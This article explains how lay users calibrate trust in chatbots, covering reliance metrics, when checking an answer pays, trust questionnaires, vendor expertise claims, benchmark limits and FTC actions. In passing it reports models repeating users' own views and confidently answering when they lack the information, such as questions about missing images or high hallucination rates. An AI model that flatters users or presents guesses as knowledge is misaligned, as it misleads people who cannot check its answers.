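# How lay users calibrate trust in AI chatbots compared with calculators and human experts

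## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often a source is right on the kind of question asked. The term comes from research on people who work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar automation, and researchers now apply it to people who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Calibrating trust is hardest for lay users, who have no professional training in the subject they ask about. They often cannot tell from an answer whether it is right, but they must still decide whether to act on it.

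Suppose a parent wants to know how much of a liquid painkiller to give a child who weighs 18 kilograms, and the leaflet allows 15 milligrams per kilogram. A calculator multiplies 15 by 18 and displays 270. It follows a fixed procedure and gives the same answer every time. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives "deterministic algebra" as the narrow kind of task for which it makes sense to assume perfect advice. But the calculator's answer covers only the multiplication, so the dose will still be wrong if the parent misread the leaflet.

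A doctor can consider whether this child should have the drug at all, by examining the child and asking about other medicines. The parent usually cannot follow the doctor's reasoning in detail, but can rely on the doctor's training, licence and legal liability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, describes the same pattern with engineers. People trust them because of the education and regulation behind the role, whoever fills it. A chatbot's answer can range as widely as a doctor's, but no fixed procedure or licence supports it. The reply comes from a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and some products also let the model search the web or pass the multiplication to a calculator. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) lists untrue statements and a tendency to repeat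 the user's own views among the known faults of such models. The parent may well get 270 milligrams from all three sources, and all three may be right, but the reasons for believing the answer differ.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a source will give good answers, though Lee and See class it as an attitude based on such beliefs. Reliance is acting on an answer, whatever the person thinks of its source. In Lee and See's account, the attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to turn it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

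People also rely on sources they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues mention a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but concludes that following the advice is the best option available. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. Similarly, if a child has a fever at night and the pharmacy is closed, a parent who thinks poorly of chatbots may still follow one's advice.

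Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Lee and See describe examples of both from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

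Both definitions judge reliance by the outcome, which can be unfair to the user. Someone who knows nothing about a subject is sensible to accept an answer that is 80% likely to be right, but one time in five an experimenter will score that decision as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual scoring on related grounds. It doesn't distinguish between people who followed the AI when it was about as likely to be right as their own judgement and people who followed it when it was clearly less likely to be right. They prefer to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Most experiments still report the outcome-based count, which is useful as long as nobody reads each instance of over-reliance as a lapse of judgement.

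### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a very good system and a mediocre one almost equally. "Specificity" describes whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A user with specific trust might trust a chatbot on the grammar of a letter but doubt it on the opening hours of a local clinic.

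Discrimination is the ability to tell a source's right answers from its wrong ones, case by case, and a person can be well calibrated without it. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated over a year, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between estimating their average error rate and identifying which particular answers are wrong.

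Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures both the calibration and the discrimination of people's confidence in chatbot answers, and compares the results with the models' own internal confidence. In general, people's confidence was less well calibrated than the models'.

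Telling right answers from wrong ones perfectly is too high a standard for a lay user. Even the confidence signals researchers extract from models typically reach an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, according to the review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. With such signals, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Some errors also follow no pattern that anyone could learn. If all of a machine's errors were like that, Schemmer and colleagues note, the best policy for performance would be to always follow the machine if it is more accurate than the person on average, and otherwise never follow it. Judging case by case improves performance only when the errors have recognisable features.

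### The advice experiment

To measure how advice changes people's answers, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it. In the standard experiment, participants therefore answer a question, see the advice, and then answer again. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge–advisor system, to study advice between people, and later replaced the human adviser with a machine.

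For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a muffin has 200 calories, sees a chatbot's figure of 400, and settles on 260. The participant has moved 60 of the 200 calories between the first guess and the chatbot's figure, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because its denominator, the difference between the two, is zero.

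*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser was described as good. Averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, so moving about halfway, a weight of 0.5, would often be sensible, but most people move less than that.

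An average weight can give a misleading picture of how individuals use advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it fully on the other 30% also scores 0.3, without ever compromising. Earlier researchers had found such a mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display with the help of a machine's recommendation, and simple averaging was the most common pattern. A larger problem with the measure is that it leaves out the quality of the advice. A weight of 0.9 can be excellent or harmful, depending on whether the adviser is right.

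Schemmer and colleagues filled that gap for questions with a right and a wrong answer. Their first measure, relative AI reliance, covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right answer / all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance covers the reverse, in which the person was right and the AI wrong:

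relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer / all cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If someone first answers "genuine", the AI advises the same and the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

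Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was right on exactly half. In the group that saw the AI's verdict with no explanation, people who had been wrong switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time. People who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time, so they switched 28.13% of the time. People who disagreed with the AI therefore followed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that they usually stuck with their own answers and could barely tell good advice from bad, although the researchers read the 71.87% as a sign that participants could recognise bad advice. The group's accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

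This is why a single score for "appropriate reliance" needs to be split into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help people catch mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

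*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and found that 20 used the answer–advice–answer design. Twenty also used novices or crowd workers, which makes them relevant to lay users, though many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' own lives. When the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the older scoring method counts the case as over-reliance, while the Schemmer measures leave it out. Published rates can therefore differ because of the scoring method, even when participants behave the same way.

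The design also has people write down their own answer before they ask the chatbot. Few people do this at home, and many ask because they have no answer at all. Committing to an answer first may make people defend it and so look more resistant to advice than they would be in ordinary use. For people who start with no opinion, the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept are simpler and more natural measures.

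### Two users with the same chatbot

Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions. User A accepts 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 70 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 19 | 4 |
| Over-reliance rate | 19/20 = 95% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
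| Share of accepted answers that are right | 76/95 = 80% | 70/74 = 95% |

User A accepts 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, so A's decisions are unrelated to whether an answer is right. User B rejects 10 right answers to A's 4, but accepts 15 fewer wrong ones. A does better than B only if rejecting a right answer is more than two and a half times as harmful as accepting a wrong one.

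Suppose A correctly believes that the chatbot is 80% reliable. A's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but the belief applies equally to all 100 answers, so it doesn't help A identify the 20 that are wrong. If A has no better source, 80% is good enough to accept an answer, so A accepts all 100, including the wrong ones. Rejecting every fifth answer regardless of content would lead to more mistakes. On average, A would accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That makes 32 mistakes, compared with 20 from accepting everything.

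Real experiments show the same weakness. The framework of Guo and colleagues separates two ways of losing points, which are following the AI too often or too seldom overall and following it on the wrong cases. To isolate the second, they calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would have scored by following the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but on the best-chosen cases. They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. They lost most of the points by following it on the wrong questions. A warning that slightly lowered everyone's trust would have done little to reduce that loss.

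Over-reliance rates also need to be interpreted alongside the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot improved until it was right on 98 of 100 questions and A's habits stayed the same, A's over-reliance rate would still be 95%, but A would accept about two wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 19. Whether the habit is a problem would depend on what those two answers are about.

### When checking pays

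Users can do more than accept or reject. They can check, by asking for evidence, consulting another source or redoing the work. Checking takes time and sometimes money, so it pays only when

chance of error × loss the error would cause > cost of checking

This assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half of them, the left side shrinks by half.

Suppose a chatbot converts a recipe from cups to grams and gets such conversions wrong one time in 50. If a spoiled cake would cost $5, the expected loss is 10 cents. Looking up the conversion takes two minutes, which the cook values at 40 cents, so the cook does better to skip the check. Now suppose the question is about the child's painkiller, with the same one-in-50 chance of error. If a wrong dose could do harm that the parent would pay $5,000 to avoid, the expected loss is $100, and checking the leaflet is worth the two minutes.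 The chatbot is equally reliable in both cases, but checking is worthwhile only in the second because an error could do much more harm.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then choose how thoroughly to verify the result. A light check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one means recomputing the answer, comparing outside sources or consulting an expert. One of the paper's cost functions is s + s²/2, where s is the depth of the check from 0 to 1. The added cost of going slightly deeper is proportional to 1 + s, so it doubles between the lightest check and the deepest. With a cost function like this, a quick check is often worthwhile when a full audit is not.

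The rule uses the chance that the particular answer is wrong, so a user who can tell which answers are doubtful needs fewer checks. If each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and each undetected error as a loss of 10, the two users described earlier should act differently. For A, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of 2 units, so A should check all 100 answers and lose 100 units. B checks only the 26 answers set aside as doubtful, of which 16 are wrong. The other 74 each have about a 5% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of about half a unit, so checking them would lose more than it saved. B loses 26 units to checks and 40 to the four missed errors, a total of 66 compared with A's 100, while checking about a quarter as many answers.

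A check is also worth nothing if no result could change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) analyzes 74 scenarios in which a decision-maker can pay to test a partner of uncertain reliability, and calculates that skipping the test is better in 32 of them. In one, the test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven decision-makers paid for that test, but they were language models, so the result doesn't show how often people over-check. The calculation applies to people too, so leaving an answer unchecked is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

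People seem to follow the rule roughly. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people over-relied less when a right answer was worth more to them. They contrast wanting to avoid sending a boss an unprofessional email with judging the mood of a tweet. But users don't know the true chance of error, so they have to rely on their own estimate. If they estimate 1% when the true chance is 10%, checking looks ten times less worthwhile than it is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should review an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop altogether.

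### What trust questionnaires can show

Asking people how much they trust a chatbot costs far less than running an advice experiment, and several questionnaires now exist. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, developed a six-item scale with 1,000 respondents in the United States. The answers fell into two groups, which they named closeness and reliance. Scores were higher among people who had used language models, and correlated with openness and extraversion. Researchers can use such a scale to compare groups, track attitudes over time and separate warm feelings towards a chatbot from confidence in its competence. However, "reliance" here is self-reported, and the study did not observe whether people accepted or rejected a chatbot's answers.

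In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They gave 385 people in Britain a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or wait. Participants then read advice written by an OpenAI model, chose again, and rated their trust and distrust in that advice. Among the 146 who had at first disagreed with the AI, the trust score had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to its advice. The correlation was 0.24 for an older general-purpose scale for automated systems and 0.07 for a measure of people's general tendency to trust technology. Questions about the specific advice thus predicted behaviour better than questions about technology in general. Still, even the best of the three scores accounted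 for only 12% of the variation in switching (0.35 squared).

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a somewhat closer link. Participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Other studies have found large gaps between reported and actual reliance. Love and colleagues cite one, on a conversational assistant for reading-comprehension questions, in which the gap was so wide that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

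Even a perfect correlation between trust scores and reliance would not show whether trust is calibrated. Kopka and colleagues counted a switch to the AI's advice as reliance whether or not the advice was right, so a high score predicts that people will follow more of both the good and the bad advice. Trust scores are also on a different scale from accuracy, which is a percentage, so nobody can say whether a score of 4 out of 5 is too high. To measure calibration, a researcher has to ask something like "How many of the next 100 answers will be right?" and then count how many are. Measuring discrimination requires asking about each answer separately or watching what people do with it.

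A questionnaire can miss differences in how people use an AI's advice. In the hotel-review experiment, a second group saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted. People who had been wrong switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time with highlighting and 29.59% without it. Average trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was nearly the same, at 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without it.

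## What vendors claim for their chatbots and how far the claims hold

People who have not yet used a chatbot have no record of its answers to judge it by. They have often heard about it from the company that sells it, either directly or through the news. Companies compare their chatbots with experts but also warn that the chatbots make mistakes.

### Claims of expertise

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025. At a briefing before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model to feel like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). In its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI promised to put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". According to Fortune (2025), the company also said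 the model provided "the best answer, every time".

Microsoft has made stronger claims in medicine. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) introduced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and wrote that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. "Superintelligence" usually means ability far beyond that of any human. By October 2026, the company had published another article, titled *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

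OpenAI's 2026 launches focused more on work that users can hand over. In September the company presented GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", where "aligned" means that a model does what its developers and users intend. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, continued: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." OpenAI also asked users directly for more trust, telling them that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment" (quoted in 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*).

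OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra under the heading "A new standard for professional work", and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards". OpenAI also called it the best model in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Its evidence included a score nine percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on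 a test of scientific computing tasks. A lead like that supports a ranking, but even the best available model can often be wrong.

### Warnings in the same products

ChatGPT displays a notice below the text box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have similar notices. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 announcement that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional" and suggested that people use it to understand results, prepare questions for a doctor and weigh their options.

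OpenAI used similar language in January 2026 for ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. The company reported that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It said the new product was designed to "support, not replace, medical care" and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but it also offered help with understanding recent test results. Someone who asks whether a high cholesterol reading is serious may not see the difference between having the result explained and getting a diagnosis.

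These warnings are consistent with the claims, since a system can outscore doctors on a test and still make mistakes, as doctors do. But neither the claims nor the warnings give users an error rate they can use. "Can make mistakes" is true of both a chatbot that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in ten thousand. The notice is also the same under every answer, so it can't help users identify the wrong ones, though it may affect how much they check.

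### What an expert-level claim rests on

Companies usually base such claims on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition for high school students and 46.2% on the difficult part of a health benchmark that physicians helped design. The most powerful version scored 88.4% on a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 internally on professional work in more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering, and found it "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases", which means that experts did better in the other half.

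OpenAI ran all these tests with the models set to reason at length, and noted that this was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. People who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of the model, so their answers could come from a different system than the one whose score was announced.

Some published figures are comparisons with older models. With web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an earlier model. This is useful to people who know how reliable GPT-4o was, but newcomers can't tell from it how often GPT-5's responses contain errors. If 20% of GPT-4o's responses contained an error, GPT-5's rate would be 11%, and if 2% did, it would be 1.1%.

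"PhD-level expert in any topic" can suggest qualities that no benchmark score establishes. People who can solve the hardest problems in a field can nearly always handle the easy ones, so a listener may expect the same of a chatbot. Good experts also recognise questions outside their field, refer the client to someone else, and answer for their mistakes. OpenAI's standard terms of use at the time of the GPT-5 launch, however, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

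Test questions also differ from the questions people ask at home. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and edited them so that a program could mark the answers. One problem originally asked how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a certain kind of solid. The researchers added a formula for how the solid responds, the strength of the interaction, a frequency, a refractive index, the particles' speed and two possible masses. A later check still found two problems that left some conventions open.

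Nobody edits a parent's question about a painkiller in this way. If the parent doesn't mention the child's weight, or another medicine the child is taking with the same ingredient, a chatbot can calculate correctly and still give dangerous advice unless it asks for the missing information. OpenAI tested an extreme case of missing information by removing the images from questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The improvement is large, but scores on the complete questions would not have revealed the problem. Patients also have to know which symptoms to mention, and an Oxford study found that chatbots working alone did far better on medical scenarios than members of the public who used them for help.

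### Where the claims hold up

The best models of late 2026 justify the comparison with experts on complete questions with definite answers. Chandra and colleagues tested five AI agents on a set of problems. By their account, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. The agents were language models equipped with tools for writing programs and, in one of two rounds, searching the web.

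| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers at first marked several more answers wrong, until the experts looked again and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences between scores mean little. If the 50 problems are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on similar problems runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

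The gap between the first and last rows matters more to a lay user. Someone who reads that AI can do research physics may then use a weaker model that fails on half of the same problems. Gemini and GLM, for example, took formulas for a five-dimensional space from an earlier paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the errors by models other than Astra and Opus would have been obvious to an expert. Most other readers would find the mathematics plausible whether or not it was correct.

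One error can also cause others. GLM did worse with web search than without it largely because it got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems, and the mistake carried through the rest. A chatbot user who asks follow-up questions runs a similar risk, since later answers may build on an early mistake. Agreement among those answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct than it appears.

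The 98% also refers to final answers only. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, was built on the view that a matching number doesn't prove the reasoning behind it is valid. This matters little to someone who needs only the number, but more to a student who wants to learn from the explanation. Chandra and colleagues also warn against equating their result with all-round excellence in research. In their experience, current agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding a simpler one that is equally interesting, so physicists still have to choose the question.

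Microsoft's evidence is also strong within its limits. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how MAI-DxO gathers information about a case in steps. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. The October 2026 study in *Science* tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to what emergency departments usually see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the complex cases the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not.

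The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the conditions. MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with them. The 2025 claim of "more than four times" came from a comparison with 21 generalist doctors who had no access to search, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack reported in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. On the more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, a ratio of 1.7. This margin is still wide, and it is probably more relevant to most patients, whose illnesses are not the kind described in medical journals.

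Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The cases were simulated, so the scores don't show whether patients would recover sooner. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

Another study, by researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, compared emergency-room diagnoses by physicians with those of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, reported that the model did better. On this evidence, it is a mistake to dismiss a leading model's medical answer simply because it came from a machine. But most people use a chatbot other than MAI-DxO, and they can't order a blood test partway through a conversation at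 home.

### What happens when a model doesn't know

A good expert will sometimes say "I don't know". Chatbots differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

hallucination rate = wrong answers given / all questions the model did not answer correctly

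The rate is 0% for a model that declines every question it can't answer and 100% for one that always guesses. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are for the maximum effort setting.

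It would be easy to read 59% as the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong, but the rate leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose two chatbots each face 100 obscure factual questions. The first can answer 70 of them and has a hallucination rate of 59%, while the second can answer 60 and has a rate of 4%. (The rates are from the tests, but the 70 and 60 are invented.)

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
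|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 12 | 38 |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 18/88 = 20% | 2/62 = 3% |

The first chatbot knows more, and a user who can spot its mistakes might prefer it. A lay user usually can't spot them, and would do better to believe an answer from the second. On easy questions the difference nearly disappears. If the first chatbot could answer 98 out of 100 questions, it would guess wrongly on only about one of the other two. Web search should also help, because a chatbot that can look things up has fewer answers to guess.

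Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall for capability in the same month it recorded the 59%. A high ranking therefore doesn't show whether a model will admit when it doesn't know something, which a person might well expect of a "PhD-level expert".

### How much trust the evidence supports

Users can reasonably place high trust in a leading model when a question is well posed, supplies the relevant facts and has a definite answer. Many everyday questions are of this kind, including calculations, standard explanations and widely documented facts. Lay users whose rough working disagrees with the model on such a question should usually suspect their own working first, as even the physicists who wrote the problems for Chandra and colleagues sometimes had to.

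Trust should be lower for obscure details, such as the date of a minor event or the wording of a local rule, where the choice of model makes a large difference. For personal questions about health, money or law, a user can have good reason to trust a chatbot's general knowledge but doubt that it has the facts of the case. Adding the missing facts may then help more than getting a second opinion on the same incomplete question.

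Long tasks that a chatbot carries out alone raise separate problems. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite the model's impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that it could still make the model better to use. These complaints don't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to check the finished work, even from a model that rarely gets individual questions wrong.

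### Legal limits on capability claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising regardless of the technology involved. Under its long-standing policies, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

The FTC applied these rules to DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer and had not hired or retained any lawyers. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The final order, from early 2025, bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless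 it has evidence.

Claims with numbers are easier for a regulator to test. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' conditions and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate.

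A remark that a chatbot "feels like" an expert is harder to challenge than a precise claim because American law generally tolerates puffery, vague praise or opinion that a reasonable buyer wouldn't take as a statement of fact. The DoNotPay case shows that comparing a chatbot to a professional can go beyond puffery when a company sells its product as a substitute for one. OpenAI expressly denies in its medical disclaimers that its product is such a substitute. The law thus restricts precise claims more than vague ones, although a precise and honest error rate would be far more useful to someone deciding how much to trust a chatbot.

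California has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026. It prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, in advertising or in the product, that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice. A company whose chatbot called itself a doctor would break the rule, but one that described its chatbot as "PhD-level" probably would not, because a PhD is not a licence to practise medicine.

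## How vendors' claims shape what users expect

A vendor's claims shape how good users expect a chatbot to be. That expectation affects how users see their first conversations, and experience revises it, at least in part. Consumer researchers have studied this sequence for decades as "expectation disconfirmation". They argue that a buyer's satisfaction depends on how the product compares with what the buyer expected, and that continued use brings expectations closer to reality.

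Using a product is less likely to correct people's expectations when they can't see its faults, and lay users miss many of a chatbot's errors. Suppose an advertisement leads someone to expect 95 right answers out of 100, and the chatbot gives 85. If the user notices only five of the 15 errors, the chatbot will seem to have been right 95 times. The advertisement will then seem accurate, although the chatbot made three times as many errors as the user expected.

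### True and false descriptions of the same models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) followed people from the first description of a model to their opinion after using it. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant used one of six language models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

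Before starting, participants saw a landing page that introduced a model from the same family as the one they would use. It gave the model's name and release year, and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4 alongside the family's other models. A third of participants saw a page describing the model they then used. Another third were "oversold" with a page describing a stronger model, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5. The remaining third were "undersold" with a page describing a weaker model.

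Questionnaires then measured what participants expected.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary, and researchers conventionally call a gap of 0.5 medium-sized. Most of the gap in intelligence came from the unflattering descriptions. Undersold participants rated intelligence 0.54 points lower than the accurate group did, while oversold participants rated it only 0.13 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On usefulness, neither group differed reliably from the accurate one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that modest descriptions lower expectations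 than that inflated ones raise them. One reason may be that a third of the accurate group also read about the best model in their model family.

According to one sentence in the paper, participants completed the first questionnaires before they saw the landing page, in which case the page could not have influenced their answers. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as responses to the page.

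### First use and second thoughts

Participants then worked with their model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, and were more likely to give bare commands such as "try again". The undersold group wrote longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. The oversold group's final acronyms were about twice as similar to the model's own wording (0.32 compared with 0.17, where 1 means identical text).

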